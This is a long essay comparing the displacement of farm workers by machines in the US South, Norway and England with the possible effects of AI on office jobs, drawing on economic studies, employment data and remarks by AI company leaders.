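The Mississippi flood of 1927 gives the clearest evidence that workers could leave before mechanisation. The river broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. The Red Cross set up camps that held 45% of the Black population of the flooded areas in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas, and white planters in effect ran them. Planters forced Black residents to work on the levees or on their farms, and guards beat people who tried to leave. The Red Cross issued passes so that planters could get their workers back, but many families went to Chicago and other Northern cities instead of returning.

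Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used census data from 1900 to 1970 to compare counties flooded by the Mississippi in 1927 with others in the same state that had been similar before the flood. The Black population of the flooded counties fell at once and did not recover. Landowners in those counties then bought more machinery and ran larger farms than landowners in the comparison counties. Some of this happened well before cotton pickers were on sale. An engineering magazine reported in November 1927 that machinery salesmen were already busy in districts that most families had left.

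Hornbeck and Naidu find the data less consistent with other ways the flood might have affected farming, such as by changing the soil or destroying old equipment. As a check, they looked at counties near other large Southern rivers that had not flooded, and found little relative change in population or farming.

Farming in the flooded counties modernised, but the land did not become more valuable. This fits with planters having profited from cheap labour and tried hard to keep it. Southern states had laws against hiring another planter's workers and against being unemployed and homeless. A Black sharecropper in the 1920s could therefore be better off leaving, which the landowner tried to prevent, and the machine replaced someone who had already gone. The flood shows that departures can cause mechanisation, but not how many of the people who left in the 1950s went before the machine arrived.

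### Changing jobs, or having children who did not farm

A country's farm workforce can shrink without any farmer changing jobs. Suppose half the men born in 1930 farm all their lives, but only a quarter of those born in 1960 do. As the older men retire, farming's share of employment falls.

Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2021), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, used successive censuses to follow men aged 25 to 59 by year of birth in 52 countries, mostly since 1960. On average, the share working in agriculture fell by 2.1% a year, for example from 40% to a little over 39%. About 56% of the fall came from younger generations replacing older ones, and the rest from men within the same generation leaving farming.

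The 56% may overstate the lasting difference between generations. A man of 55 may still be farming because nobody else would hire him, which makes his generation look more attached to farming than it was. When Porzio and colleagues allowed for the effect of age, the share due to new generations fell to 38%. The split also varied widely between countries. In Brazil most of the decline came from men leaving agriculture during their working lives, while in Indonesia it came mainly from the young not entering.

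The data begin at age 25, so these figures treat a young man who left his father's farm at twenty as part of a generation that did not farm. They also include men without jobs, so some of those who "left" farming had stopped working altogether. Still, around half of the decline seems to have come from adults giving up farm work, which is a large disruption.

Schooling helped determine which young people left farming. In the pooled data, each extra year of schooling in a generation was associated with about 10% lower farm employment (for example, 27% instead of 30%). Porzio and colleagues studied school reforms and political upheavals to test whether schooling was the cause. In Mozambique, children who reached school age during the war of independence got no more schooling than those just before them, and as adults they were more likely to farm than the earlier trend would predict. Generations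 whose schooling grew faster after a reform also left farming faster.

According to Heinicke and Grove, Wright argues that politicians in the American South deliberately withheld education from people who might otherwise have left the region. Median schooling in 1950 was 7.6 years in Louisiana and 8.1 in Mississippi, and schools for Black children were worse than those for white children. When growers stopped needing pickers, many Black Southerners had little of the education that made it easier to find other work.

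### Norway's milkmaids

In Norway, many of the people who lost farm work to the milking machine were better off in the end. Milking cows by hand was women's work, and farms commonly hired unmarried women between 16 and 25 to do it. The government lifted restrictions on farm equipment imports in 1951. During the 1950s the number of milking machines rose from about 6,400 to 39,900, and between 1948 and 1961 the number of women hired as farm hands fell by 80%. The machine spread quickly partly because it was cheap. It cost about half a year's wages for a male farm servant, or a fifth of the price of a tractor, and was worth buying on a farm with as few as four cows.

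Ager, Goñi and Salvanes (2023), in *Gender-Biased Technological Change*, used official registers to follow about 380,000 women from rural districts. They compared women who were 16 to 25 when many local farms had milking machines with women who were that age when few did. The researchers expected the machines to have the largest effect in districts with many cows per farm in 1929, before the machines came.

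The American Economic Association's *Technological change and the transformation of women's work in the twentieth century* (2026) summarises the published version of the study, which follows people who turned 16 in 1970. In the first five years, each additional milking machine per farm in a woman's home district was associated with a fall of 4 to 13 percentiles in the national income ranking. Most districts differed by much less than one machine per farm, so the typical loss was smaller. The effect began to reverse after about 15 years. After 20 to 25 years, women from districts with many machines consistently ranked above those from districts with few, and they had gained about five percentiles relative to men from the same districts.

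The women did better because they moved to towns and stayed in education longer. They were also more likely to take skilled jobs, often in the growing public services. Ager and colleagues argue that many of them could already have earned more in a city but had stayed because leaving meant losing family ties and paying for training. When the milking work disappeared, staying became less attractive. Young men could still find work nearby in construction, fishing or forestry, so fewer of them left. The children of women from the affected districts also got more schooling and higher incomes.

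The lasting effects on women were modest on average. A fairly large difference in exposure to the machines (one standard deviation) made a woman about two percentage points less likely to work in farming later in life and 0.8 points more likely to move to a city. It also raised her place in the income ranking at 45 by nearly one. These averages include all young women from a district, even those who never milked cows for a living, so the effect on the milkmaids themselves was probably larger.

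To check whether the dairy districts were already changing faster, Ager and colleagues compared women in the 1900 and 1910 censuses and found no difference between districts. It is less clear how far the study's findings apply to other people. Everyone in the main sample was young when the machines arrived. Farms let hired young women go first, then stopped relying on unmarried sisters, aunts and cousins, but the study does not follow older women. It also cannot show what would have happened in a weak economy, because Norway's grew by about 4% a year after the war.

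### Owners, tenants and hired workers

Who gained depended largely on who owned land. American farmers spent about $2.2 billion on tractors in 1955, only about 6% of their production and living expenses. One of the tractor's main attractions was that it let them plough and plant on time without relying on hired help, but hired hands lost wages as a result. Owners also received the Soil Bank payments, and those who could buy or rent more land had the machinery to work it.

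Landowners did not always gain from mechanisation. Horses and mules ate the produce of about 93 million acres of American cropland in 1915, but only 5 million in 1960. Farmers used most of the freed land to grow food and fibre for people, which probably lowered crop prices for everyone, including farmers who still used horses. Owners of small farms could therefore lose income because other farmers had mechanised.

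Southern sharecroppers who lost their plots could expect to lose their homes as well, because they lived in cabins beside the landowner's fields. Many landowners had also given their Black tenants, who were denied legal rights, some protection from white violence, partly to keep them as tenants. When machines replaced the tenants, owners no longer had that reason to protect them.

The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that Southern landowners opposed federal welfare laws because the laws would have made workers less dependent on their employers, and that the region's politicians dropped their opposition once the cotton picker removed the need for a large, low-paid workforce. Grove and Heinicke think the machines helped Black Americans in the long run because landowners then had less to gain from blocking civil rights.

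Few of the people who moved North went straight from a farm to a factory. The migrants generally earned more than they had in the South. But they competed for jobs with Black workers already in the North, whose wages fell as a result, according to the economist Leah Boustan. Housing segregation in American cities increased with the migration, and the gap between Black and white unemployment widened.

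The people who stayed may have fared worst. Cotton growers in the 1950s complained that the best young men had gone to the cities, leaving more women, children and older men among the pickers. The people who left tended to have the most schooling and the best chance of a good wage elsewhere. Grove and Heinicke suggest that many of those who stayed did badly, and note that the old cotton belt still has some of the deepest rural poverty in the country. Nobody knows how many displaced pickers never left, because the statistics cover only cotton or migrants.

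### What made it possible to leave

What happened to displaced farm workers depended most on the demand for workers in cities. When urban jobs disappeared in the early 1930s, the usual movement off American farms briefly reversed. In the 1940s factories hired farm workers faster than machines could replace them, and cotton pickers' pay rose. The last pickers were displaced at a worse time. Most of the displacement in the South came after 1959, and national unemployment was 6.7% in 1961.

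Jobs in cities helped only the people who could get them. The American economy also grew in the 1950s, but Black Southerners arrived in Northern cities with less schooling than the people they competed with for work, and they faced discrimination in jobs and housing. In Norway, rural women could get the education that office work, teaching and nursing required, but they often had to move to get it. Women from districts without secondary schools or colleges were the most likely to leave after milking machines arrived.

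The workers' age also mattered. The Norwegian women took about fifteen years to overtake women from districts with fewer machines, but they had started at 16 and still had decades of work ahead of them. A cotton picker of fifty would have reached retirement age before completing such a slow recovery.

Displaced American farm workers also got very little help. Federal and state governments paid for research into machine harvesting and helped growers adopt it, but proposals to retrain displaced farm workers or help them move failed. By contrast, the federal government has long run a programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports.

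## Whether workers displaced by AI would find other work

Many people who left American farms found better-paid work in towns, but the cotton pickers whom machines replaced last, and who had the least schooling, often did not. If AI took over office workers' tasks, their chances of finding other work would depend on how much new demand for workers appeared.

### How machines change the demand for labour

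The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat the economy as a long list of tasks, some of which people do and some of which machines do. In their model, a new machine affects the demand for labour in three ways:

change in labour demand = productivity effect − displacement + new tasks

Displacement is the loss of work to machines. The productivity effect is the extra demand for people in the remaining tasks, which arises because customers buy more of the cheaper product or spend the money they save on something else. New tasks are kinds of work that did not exist before, such as repairing the machines. The full model also accounts for shifts in spending between industries that employ many people and industries that employ few.

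A machine that saves little money can be worse for workers than one that saves a lot. In an invented economy with 100 workers, a machine takes over the tasks of 20. If lower costs raise the demand for the other 80 by 5%, that adds 4 workers, and if new tasks employ 10 more, total demand for workers falls by 6. If the machine costs almost as much as the people it replaces, it still displaces 20 workers, but customers save so little that the increase in demand adds perhaps one worker. With the same 10 employed in new tasks, total demand falls by 9.

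The tractor removed far more farm work than it created. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it had removed the work of at least 1.72 million people. The clearest new task on the farm was looking after tractors and their equipment, which took about 100 million more hours a year in 1960 than in 1944, or the work of 50,000 people. Cheaper food created little extra farm work, because people who already have enough to eat do not eat much more when prices fall. In *More than programming?*, Walsh (2023) calls work with a fixed amount to do, such as window cleaning, a closed job. Automating an open job, such as chemistry, lets people do more of it.

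Most of the new tasks arose outside farming. In 1955, farmers spent $1.1 billion on fuel and lubricants for tractors, $0.7 billion on new tractors and $0.4 billion on repairs and maintenance, which supported jobs in refineries, factories and workshops. Many more new jobs were unrelated to tractors. As food took up less of their budgets, families spent more on other things, and the industries that supplied those things hired people.

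A country can therefore gain as many jobs as it loses while one region or occupation loses more than it gains. Acemoglu and Restrepo found this when they studied industrial robots in the United States between 1993 and 2007. In the 2017 version of their study, which Walsh cites, each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.5%, and other occupations did not make up the loss. Walsh adds that no economic law requires a new technology to create as many jobs as it destroys.

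AI could also change the last term in the sum, the new tasks that go to workers. Tractors could not do the factory and office work that grew while farming shrank. If AI can learn a new task about as quickly as a person can, employers may give it the new tasks too, leaving workers to rely on the productivity effect alone.

### The horse argument

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses in 1952 and again in 1983. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, although railways had replaced the stagecoach and the telegraph had replaced the Pony Express. Engines then replaced most of the animals in about fifty years, which no one judging by past experience would have expected. In 1952 Leontief expected that shorter working hours and a different distribution of income would let people adapt. By 1983 he was more pessimistic and concluded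 that human labour would lose its importance as horse labour had.

Delong (2015), in *What would “peak human” look like?*, uses the horse to challenge a standard argument in economics. The argument is that technology lowers prices, consumers spend what they save on other things, and this spending creates jobs for anyone machines displace. Delong observes that nothing in this reasoning applies only to humans, so it should also have guaranteed that horses could always earn enough to cover their feed.

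A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, as well as grazing on pasture. Suppose the crop from an acre is worth $10 after the cost of growing it. The horse's feed then costs $30 a year, because the farmer could have sold those crops. If the horse does work worth $50, it is worth keeping. If a tractor can do the same work for $25, the horse loses its owner $5 a year, even before anyone has groomed it. (The prices are invented.)

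If crop prices fell and the feed cost only $24, the horse would again be worth keeping, by a dollar. But a slightly better tractor would make it unprofitable again. Commonweal retells Leontief's point that smaller oat rations might have delayed the tractor but would not have stopped it. Similarly, a pay cut can keep a worker cheaper than a machine for a while, but if the machine keeps getting cheaper, staying cheaper than it will eventually require pay below what the worker needs to live on.

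The usual argument that displaced workers would find other work is that people will always be relatively better at something. Maxwell Tabarrok's *What About The Horses?* (2025) explains that this did not protect horses from being replaced because engines beat them by roughly the same margin at every job, which left them nothing to specialise in. AI's advantage over people, by contrast, varies a great deal from task to task.

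Suppose that in one hour an AI system with a robot body can write 100 reports or look after two patients, while a person can write one report or look after one patient. A person who takes over one patient for an hour frees half an hour of the system's time, which is enough for 50 reports, far more than the one report the person could have written. A horse had no such option if an engine was 100 times better at every job, because an hour of the horse's work in any of them freed only a hundredth of an hour of the engine's.

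But the person's pay cannot rise above what it would cost to have the system look after the patient. If the system costs $60 an hour to run, the most the person can earn is $30 an hour. If it costs $6, the limit is $3, and hardly anyone could live on that unless food and housing had become much cheaper too. So although the advantage of specialising guarantees people something to do, the work may not pay a living wage.

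Tabarrok accepts that prices could fall faster than people's productivity rises, but expects other things to keep wages up. Unlike horses, people can use new technology and equipment. People also own the AI systems, and Tabarrok expects them to spend much of the proceeds on things that other people make or do. Tabarrok worries most about a fairly expensive robot with human-like intelligence, which would replace many workers while adding little to total income, like the mediocre machine in the task model.

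### What people have that horses lacked

*Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee's 2015 reply to Leontief, lists several differences between people and horses. People are better than machines at some tasks, and customers sometimes want a person in particular. People can also own property, vote and, as a last resort, revolt.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought people had far better common sense than computers and were better at producing useful new ideas in most fields, and they said no robot could clear a table as well as a restaurant busboy. They thought machines were unlikely to take over from human labour within a decade, and that has proved right. But people now have far fewer mental advantages, since models can complete programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Their physical advantages have held up better. If that lasts, a displaced bookkeeper could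 move into nursing or repair work, as some farm workers moved into factories, though the pay might be poor if many other displaced office workers were applying for the same jobs.

Some people want a human teacher, therapist, barman or athlete, and better AI cannot directly remove that preference. Brynjolfsson and McAfee considered this the strongest reason to think human work will last. But the preference protects only as many jobs as customers will pay for, and many people who would prefer a human tutor may accept a much cheaper machine. Customers also need an income to pay a person.

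A person with enough shares in AI companies could live well without working, even if machines were better at everything, but few people own that much. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty, who found that the poorest half of a society generally owns little more than 5% of its wealth. They suggest a dividend for everyone, like the one Alaska pays its residents out of oil revenue. That dividend was $1,884 in 2014, or about $36 a week, so a payment that replaced wages would have to be many times larger.

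Voters could choose such a dividend, or limit the use of some machines. Leontief joked that horses might have won money from Congress if they could vote. Workers displaced by AI would keep their votes, but those votes would help them only if enough other voters supported them. The Southern sharecroppers who lost their work in the 1950s mostly owned no land, and Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting, so many had neither property nor a vote to protect them once their work was gone. They received very little public help.

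### Jobs since ChatGPT

The largest American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure, meaning the extent to which a language model could do their tasks. The table gives the change in employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

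| Workers | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |

Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is at 89% of its 2022 level. That is 19% below the 110% it would have reached if it had grown as it did in the other occupations. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap, and the economists found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

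The shortfall comes from reduced hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was no smaller in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Base pay hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of requests to Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. Where people mostly work with AI, it held up, and older workers' employment rose slightly.

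AI may not have caused all of this. Jobs with high exposure usually require a degree, and graduates have had other troubles, including disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Among firms with records back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut this to 9 points. But that adjustment may hide some of AI's effect, because AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach.

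The pandemic also distorts the trend. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, so part of the fall is the end of a boom. The ADP payroll sample contains too many large firms. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP data but only about 2 points in a national government survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

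In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024, covering eleven occupations such as accountancy, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, and compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out an average change of more than 2% in either direction.

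Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but the firms that adopted chatbots did not cause the decline. Relative to other workplaces, those that encouraged employees to use chatbots showed no change in the rates at which they hired and lost young workers.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found new tasks, the last term in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sum. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on work that did not exist before, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% at other workplaces. Most users who saved time spent it on other parts of their job. Some moved to better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to change the average.

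The Danish records end in December 2024, when models could do far less on their own, so they cannot explain why the American gap grew after that. Comparing adopters with non-adopters could also miss effects at firms that had not yet adopted AI but stopped hiring juniors because they expected it to improve. The most likely reading of both studies is that AI explains some of the recent fall in junior hiring in the United States, though probably less than the full 19%. In Denmark, chatbots had little effect on jobs in their first two years.

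There is less evidence of layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hyman and others that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed jobs in California. The slight fall in American payrolls in November 2026 is very weak evidence about AI's effects, since it covers a single month.

### Shrinking by generation

Farming shrank partly because young people chose other work. An occupation that hires fewer young people but keeps its older workers shrinks in a similar way, slowly at first. If careers last forty years and 19% fewer people enter each year than retire, employment falls by about half a percent a year and takes forty years to fall by 19%. The share of men in farming fell about four times as fast in the countries that Porzio and colleagues studied, partly because many adults also left farming.

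A decline in entry-level hiring is easier on people who already have jobs, which may explain why total employment in exposed occupations still looks healthy. It is harder on young people who have already trained. A farmer's son who took a job in town after school had not spent years preparing to farm, whereas an accounting graduate has spent years preparing for a first job that employers now offer less often. Young people's employment in less exposed occupations grew by 10%, so many are finding other work, but that growth did not quite make up for the fall in more exposed occupations.

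Employers may also run short of experienced staff later. Older workers in these occupations are valuable partly for what they learned as juniors, so firms that hire fewer juniors now will have fewer experienced people to promote in ten years. Farming did not have this problem because it needed fewer workers of every age.

### How AI developers use the farm comparison

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known version of the comparison in an October 2025 interview with Rowan Cheung. Cheung brought up the farmer, suggesting that a farmer fifty years ago would not have believed that the internet would create a billion jobs. Altman answered that farmers do something people really need, and would regard modern jobs as "playing a game to fill your time". He said people today might see future jobs the same way.

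In *Sam Altman Says If Jobs Gets Wiped Out, Maybe They Weren't Even*, a report for the news site Futurism, Landymore took this to mean that the jobs AI destroys may not have been real work. Altman's quoted words are milder, since he ranked today's jobs below farming but above future jobs. According to TechRadar, critics nevertheless thought Altman was belittling people whose jobs were at risk, while supporters thought he was talking about getting rid of repetitive, low-value tasks.

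One weakness of the comparison is that fewer than one American worker in ten still farmed in 1975, so a farmer of that time already knew plenty of people who worked in offices. A farmer in 1900, when about two workers in five farmed, would be a fairer test. That farmer could not have foreseen most modern jobs either, which supports Altman's point that people are bad at imagining new work. But this does not show whether AI would also do the new work, or whether the people who lose the old jobs would get the new ones.

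Drawing on economic history, Ben-Ishai and colleagues at Google and Alphabet observe that productivity can rise because workers produce more or because firms use fewer of them, and that it reliably leads to more jobs only when workers produce more. They also explain that earlier automation needed step-by-step instructions, while modern AI can learn from examples to do work that nobody has spelled out. Many displaced people moved into such work in the past, so AI's ability to do it weakens the historical argument for new jobs.

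Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has used the comparison more as a warning. In 2025 he predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. He repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs in an NBC interview, summarised by Stellar Moments, and compared the change with earlier ones, such as the move from farms to factories. He had also set out AI's dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends more for its remedies than its warnings.

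By May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. One reason was the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that using something more efficiently can increase demand for it. The other was Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the slowest part of a system limits its speed. By that reasoning, people would stay essential wherever AI could not yet do their part.

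Farm history is not very encouraging about two hopes for displaced workers. The first is that cheaper output will increase demand enough to create more work. Cheaper food did not lead to more farm work, because people want only a limited amount of food, though cheaper software might well lead to more software work. The second hope is that workers will still be needed for the tasks machines can't do, which limit how much automation can speed up the whole job (Amdahl's law). Picking was such a task on cotton plantations, but it protected the pickers only until someone built a machine that could pick.

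Amodei also conceded that AI is moving faster than past technologies. Agriculture's share of American employment fell by 27 percentage points between 1900 and 1950, or about half a point a year. If unemployment started at 5% and reached 10% to 20% in five years, as Amodei forecast in 2025, it would rise by one to three points a year, roughly two to six times as fast. The two measures differ, because most people who left farming did not become unemployed. But they left over several decades, and in the 1940s factories were short of workers. Payroll data up to June 2026 show no job losses on the scale Amodei forecast.

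## Resistance to farm machines and what it achieved

Most people who lost farm work to machines left or took whatever work remained. Some resisted, and a few delayed the machines by several years. English labourers broke threshing machines in 1830, tenant farmers in the American South formed a union against eviction in the 1930s, and farm labour unions in the Indian state of Kerala were still holding back rice harvesters in 2008. John and Mack Rust, who invented a cotton picker, tried to limit the harm their machine would do.

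### The Swing riots

On English farms around 1800, hired labourers spent much of the winter threshing grain with flails, which earned them up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle's threshing machine of 1786 raised output per worker about fivefold with horse power and tenfold with water power. The early machines were expensive and often broke down, but farmers bought more of them after 1810. By 1834, unemployment in the parishes with records averaged about 13% in winter and 7% in summer, and the gap between the seasons was wider where the machines had spread.

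The riots began in Kent in August 1830, after a poor harvest. Labourers burned haystacks and farm buildings, demanded money and food, and sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", a fictional leader. More than 3,000 incidents took place in 45 counties over two years. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

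Historians have also blamed the weather, strains in poor relief, and the enclosure of common land, which took away labourers' grazing. To isolate the effect of the machines, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, mostly for farms on sale or to let. They added machines listed in county farming surveys and compared the combined count with riots across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with one. After allowing for population, occupations and distance from the first riots, each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

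That comparison could mislead, because farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying a machine and the records are thin. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of them. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an indirect measure of how many machines a parish had. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine at the time, and English farmers preferred to grow it on light soils. Parishes entirely on heavy clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy clay. The two kinds of parish were alike in population density, poor relief and unrest before 1830, so a difference in riots after 1830 suggests that the machines were the cause.

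By this method, each extra machine caused 6.4 to 6.6 more riots, about seventeen times the simple estimate. That figure is too large to take literally. If newspapers mentioned only about one machine in nine, as the 36 parishes out of 320 suggest, the effect of each real machine was nearer 0.7 riots. That is still a large effect, and there is good evidence that the machines were a cause.

The link between machines and riots was weaker where labourers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes closest to one of fifteen manufacturing centres, it was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. Caprettini and Voth explain this with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" and "voice". People who could leave for a town had less reason to fight. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the commons, since labourers there had less to fall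 back on. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive. They come from the simple comparison, because the soil method is too imprecise for smaller groups of parishes.

The labourers had no union. Aidt, Leon and Satchell found that news of the riots travelled through personal and trade contacts, and that local organisers were important in spreading the riots.

### What the rioters won

Collins reports in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880* that after the riots many farmers put their machines away, either to placate the labourers or on their landlords' orders. They lost less by this than the machines had saved in wages, because farmers helped pay the local tax that supported the parish's poor, including labourers the machines had put out of work. Suppose a machine saved the farmers of a parish £100 a year in wages but added £80 to what they paid in relief. They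 would gain only £20 a year from a machine that could cost £100 to £150. (The wage and relief figures are invented, but the price is from Macdonald's *The Progress of the Early Threshing Machine*.) Some parishes even paid farmers to keep using the flail.

Machines began to spread faster after 1835, when farms needed more labour for other work. The New Poor Law of 1834 may have helped, because it cut back relief outside the workhouse, and employers often found it cheaper to keep a man on than to support his family in the workhouse. After 1850 labourers left the countryside in growing numbers, which gave farmers a stronger reason to buy machines. Even so, employers remembered the riots of 1830, and many at first threshed only their wheat by machine and left barley to the flail. Collins finds that they were still avoiding sudden job losses in the 1860s. By about 1880 machines threshed nearly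 all of Britain's grain.

On this account, the riots delayed the machines by at least five years in many places and slowed their adoption for some time after that. It is hard to say how much of the delay the riots caused, because Macdonald's maps show that farmers in the grain counties of the south-east were slow to adopt the machine long before 1830, while those in Scotland and the north-east of England adopted it quickly. A discussion-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that rioted, but the main text of the 2020 article does not include that result.

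The riots may also have helped pass the Great Reform Act of 1832, which widened the right to vote. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved the reform bill by a single vote, 302 to 301, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, asked the king for an election. The election was in effect a referendum on the bill, which the Whigs and the small group of Radicals supported and nearly all the Tories opposed.

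Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Allowing for earlier election results and the local economy, they found that each nearby riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats that reformers won. Riots more than 50 kilometres away made no clear difference, and nearby riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, held before most of the rioting. Reformers' share of seats rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831, and by this estimate the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. Aidt and Franck call that about half of the increase, although on their figures it is closer to two-fifths. Their other methods give effects two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole increase.

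Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, attributes those larger estimates to a statistical model that ignores how the effect varied between places. Saiegh concludes that the historical evidence does not support the claims that the riots were instrumental in passing the Act or that fear of revolution drove voters to the Whigs. In their own later study of the March 1831 vote, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize* (2019), Aidt and Franck found that peaceful campaigning and political self-interest also influenced members of Parliament. The riots probably won the reformers some seats, but the case that they got the Act passed is weak.

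The Act did not give the labourers the vote. It raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and the new voters had property or paid substantial rents. The Whig government that passed it had also suppressed the riots.

### Horses, tractors and tenants between the wars

In the United States, the tractor's best-organised opponents were people whose trade depended on horses, and the Horse Association of America argued their case to farmers. Olmstead and Rhode describe how critics also condemned the tractor for destroying a way of life centred on the horse. *Book Review Mule South to Tractor South*, in Small Farmer's Journal, quotes the South's leading farm journal, which protested that draft animals had not served people for thousands of years only to "get off the face of the earth" when an inventor told them to.

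The campaign could not stop farmers from buying tractors, and by the early 1920s breeders were already raising far fewer foals. Horses did stay on farms for decades, but their low price and the limits of early tractors explain that well enough without the campaign.

Southern tenants had far more to lose. Sharecroppers worked more than 80% of the farms in the lower Mississippi Delta, and more than 80% of those sharecroppers were Black, according to the Mississippi Department of Archives and History's *Cooperative Farming in Mississippi*. They had no land, tools or animals of their own and bought their food on credit from the planter's store. Few had received any cash for their share of the crop since 1920.

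Under the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, the federal government paid cotton growers to plant less so that prices would rise. During the 1930s, Southern landlords began to replace tenants and mules with tractors and hired day workers. Informed observers in the 1920s had not expected this change until someone built a working mechanical cotton picker, because plantations still needed all their pickers for the autumn harvest. Whatley argues in *Labor for the Picking* that the subsidy programme and the Depression brought the change forward.

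The programme made cotton land more valuable without securing tenants a share of the gain. Suppose an owner who splits the crop equally with tenants receives $10 an acre, an invented figure, for leaving 40 acres unplanted. The owner keeps $200 if the tenants get half of the payment too, but the full $400 if day workers have replaced them. The smaller crop also needed fewer pickers, and the Depression left many people willing to pick for a daily wage, so owners no longer had to house families all year to be sure of having pickers in the autumn. As a result, a tractor bought for the spring work saved an owner much more than it had before.

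In *New deal or no deal in the Cotton South* (2013), Depew, Fishback and Rhode found that the subsidies played a significant part in displacing both Black and white sharecroppers, although the landlords' contracts forbade this. The payments also encouraged owners to buy tractors, so it is hard to say how many families lost their homes because of the machines and how many because of the subsidies.

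The ban on evictions failed mainly because landowners ran the programme locally. Holley's *The Negro in the New Deal Resettlement Program* reports that tenants had no place on the county committees that supervised it and that the contracts gave them little protection. One Black sharecropper, quoted in Macmillan's *The American Promise*, received only $75 a year from the subsidies and explained that the politicians, the judge and the sheriff were all landlords.

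In 1934 Black and white tenants in the Arkansas and Mississippi deltas formed the Southern Tenant Farmers Union, which helped its members claim the payments they were due, according to the Mississippi Secretary of State. The tenants objected to how the government shared out the money, and unlike machine breakers, they had a written contract to support their case. But President Roosevelt depended on Southern Democrats in Congress and avoided confronting them over the region's inequalities. Macmillan's *Casualties in the Countryside* describes how subsidy cheques were also winning him the loyalty of farmers with enough land to qualify. The number of sharecroppers kept falling, and many displaced families joined the migrant workers who followed the harvests.

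A few tenants tried to leave sharecropping but keep farming. In 1936 reformers opened Delta Cooperative Farm in Mississippi and recruited former sharecroppers to work it. *Views from the Co-op* (Yelnosky, 2023) interprets the farm as resistance to the spread of large mechanised farms run with hired day workers. The cooperative had room for only a tiny fraction of the families who were losing their places on the land.

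### The Rust brothers

John Rust had picked cotton by hand as a boy in Texas and wanted to build a machine that would end the work. His brother Mack, a mechanical engineer, joined him in 1928. Their picker drew the cotton out of the open bolls with smooth, wet spindles. The brothers were socialists and feared what the machine would do to the people who picked cotton for a living.

They needed other people's money to build it. In 1930 they moved to Newllano, a cooperative community in Louisiana that invested in the project, and two years later to New Orleans. Planters at Lake Providence then paid for their experiments, and in 1935 the inventors set up a company in Memphis, the Encyclopedia of Arkansas records. Because they relied on planters for money, they were badly placed to set conditions on how planters used the machine.

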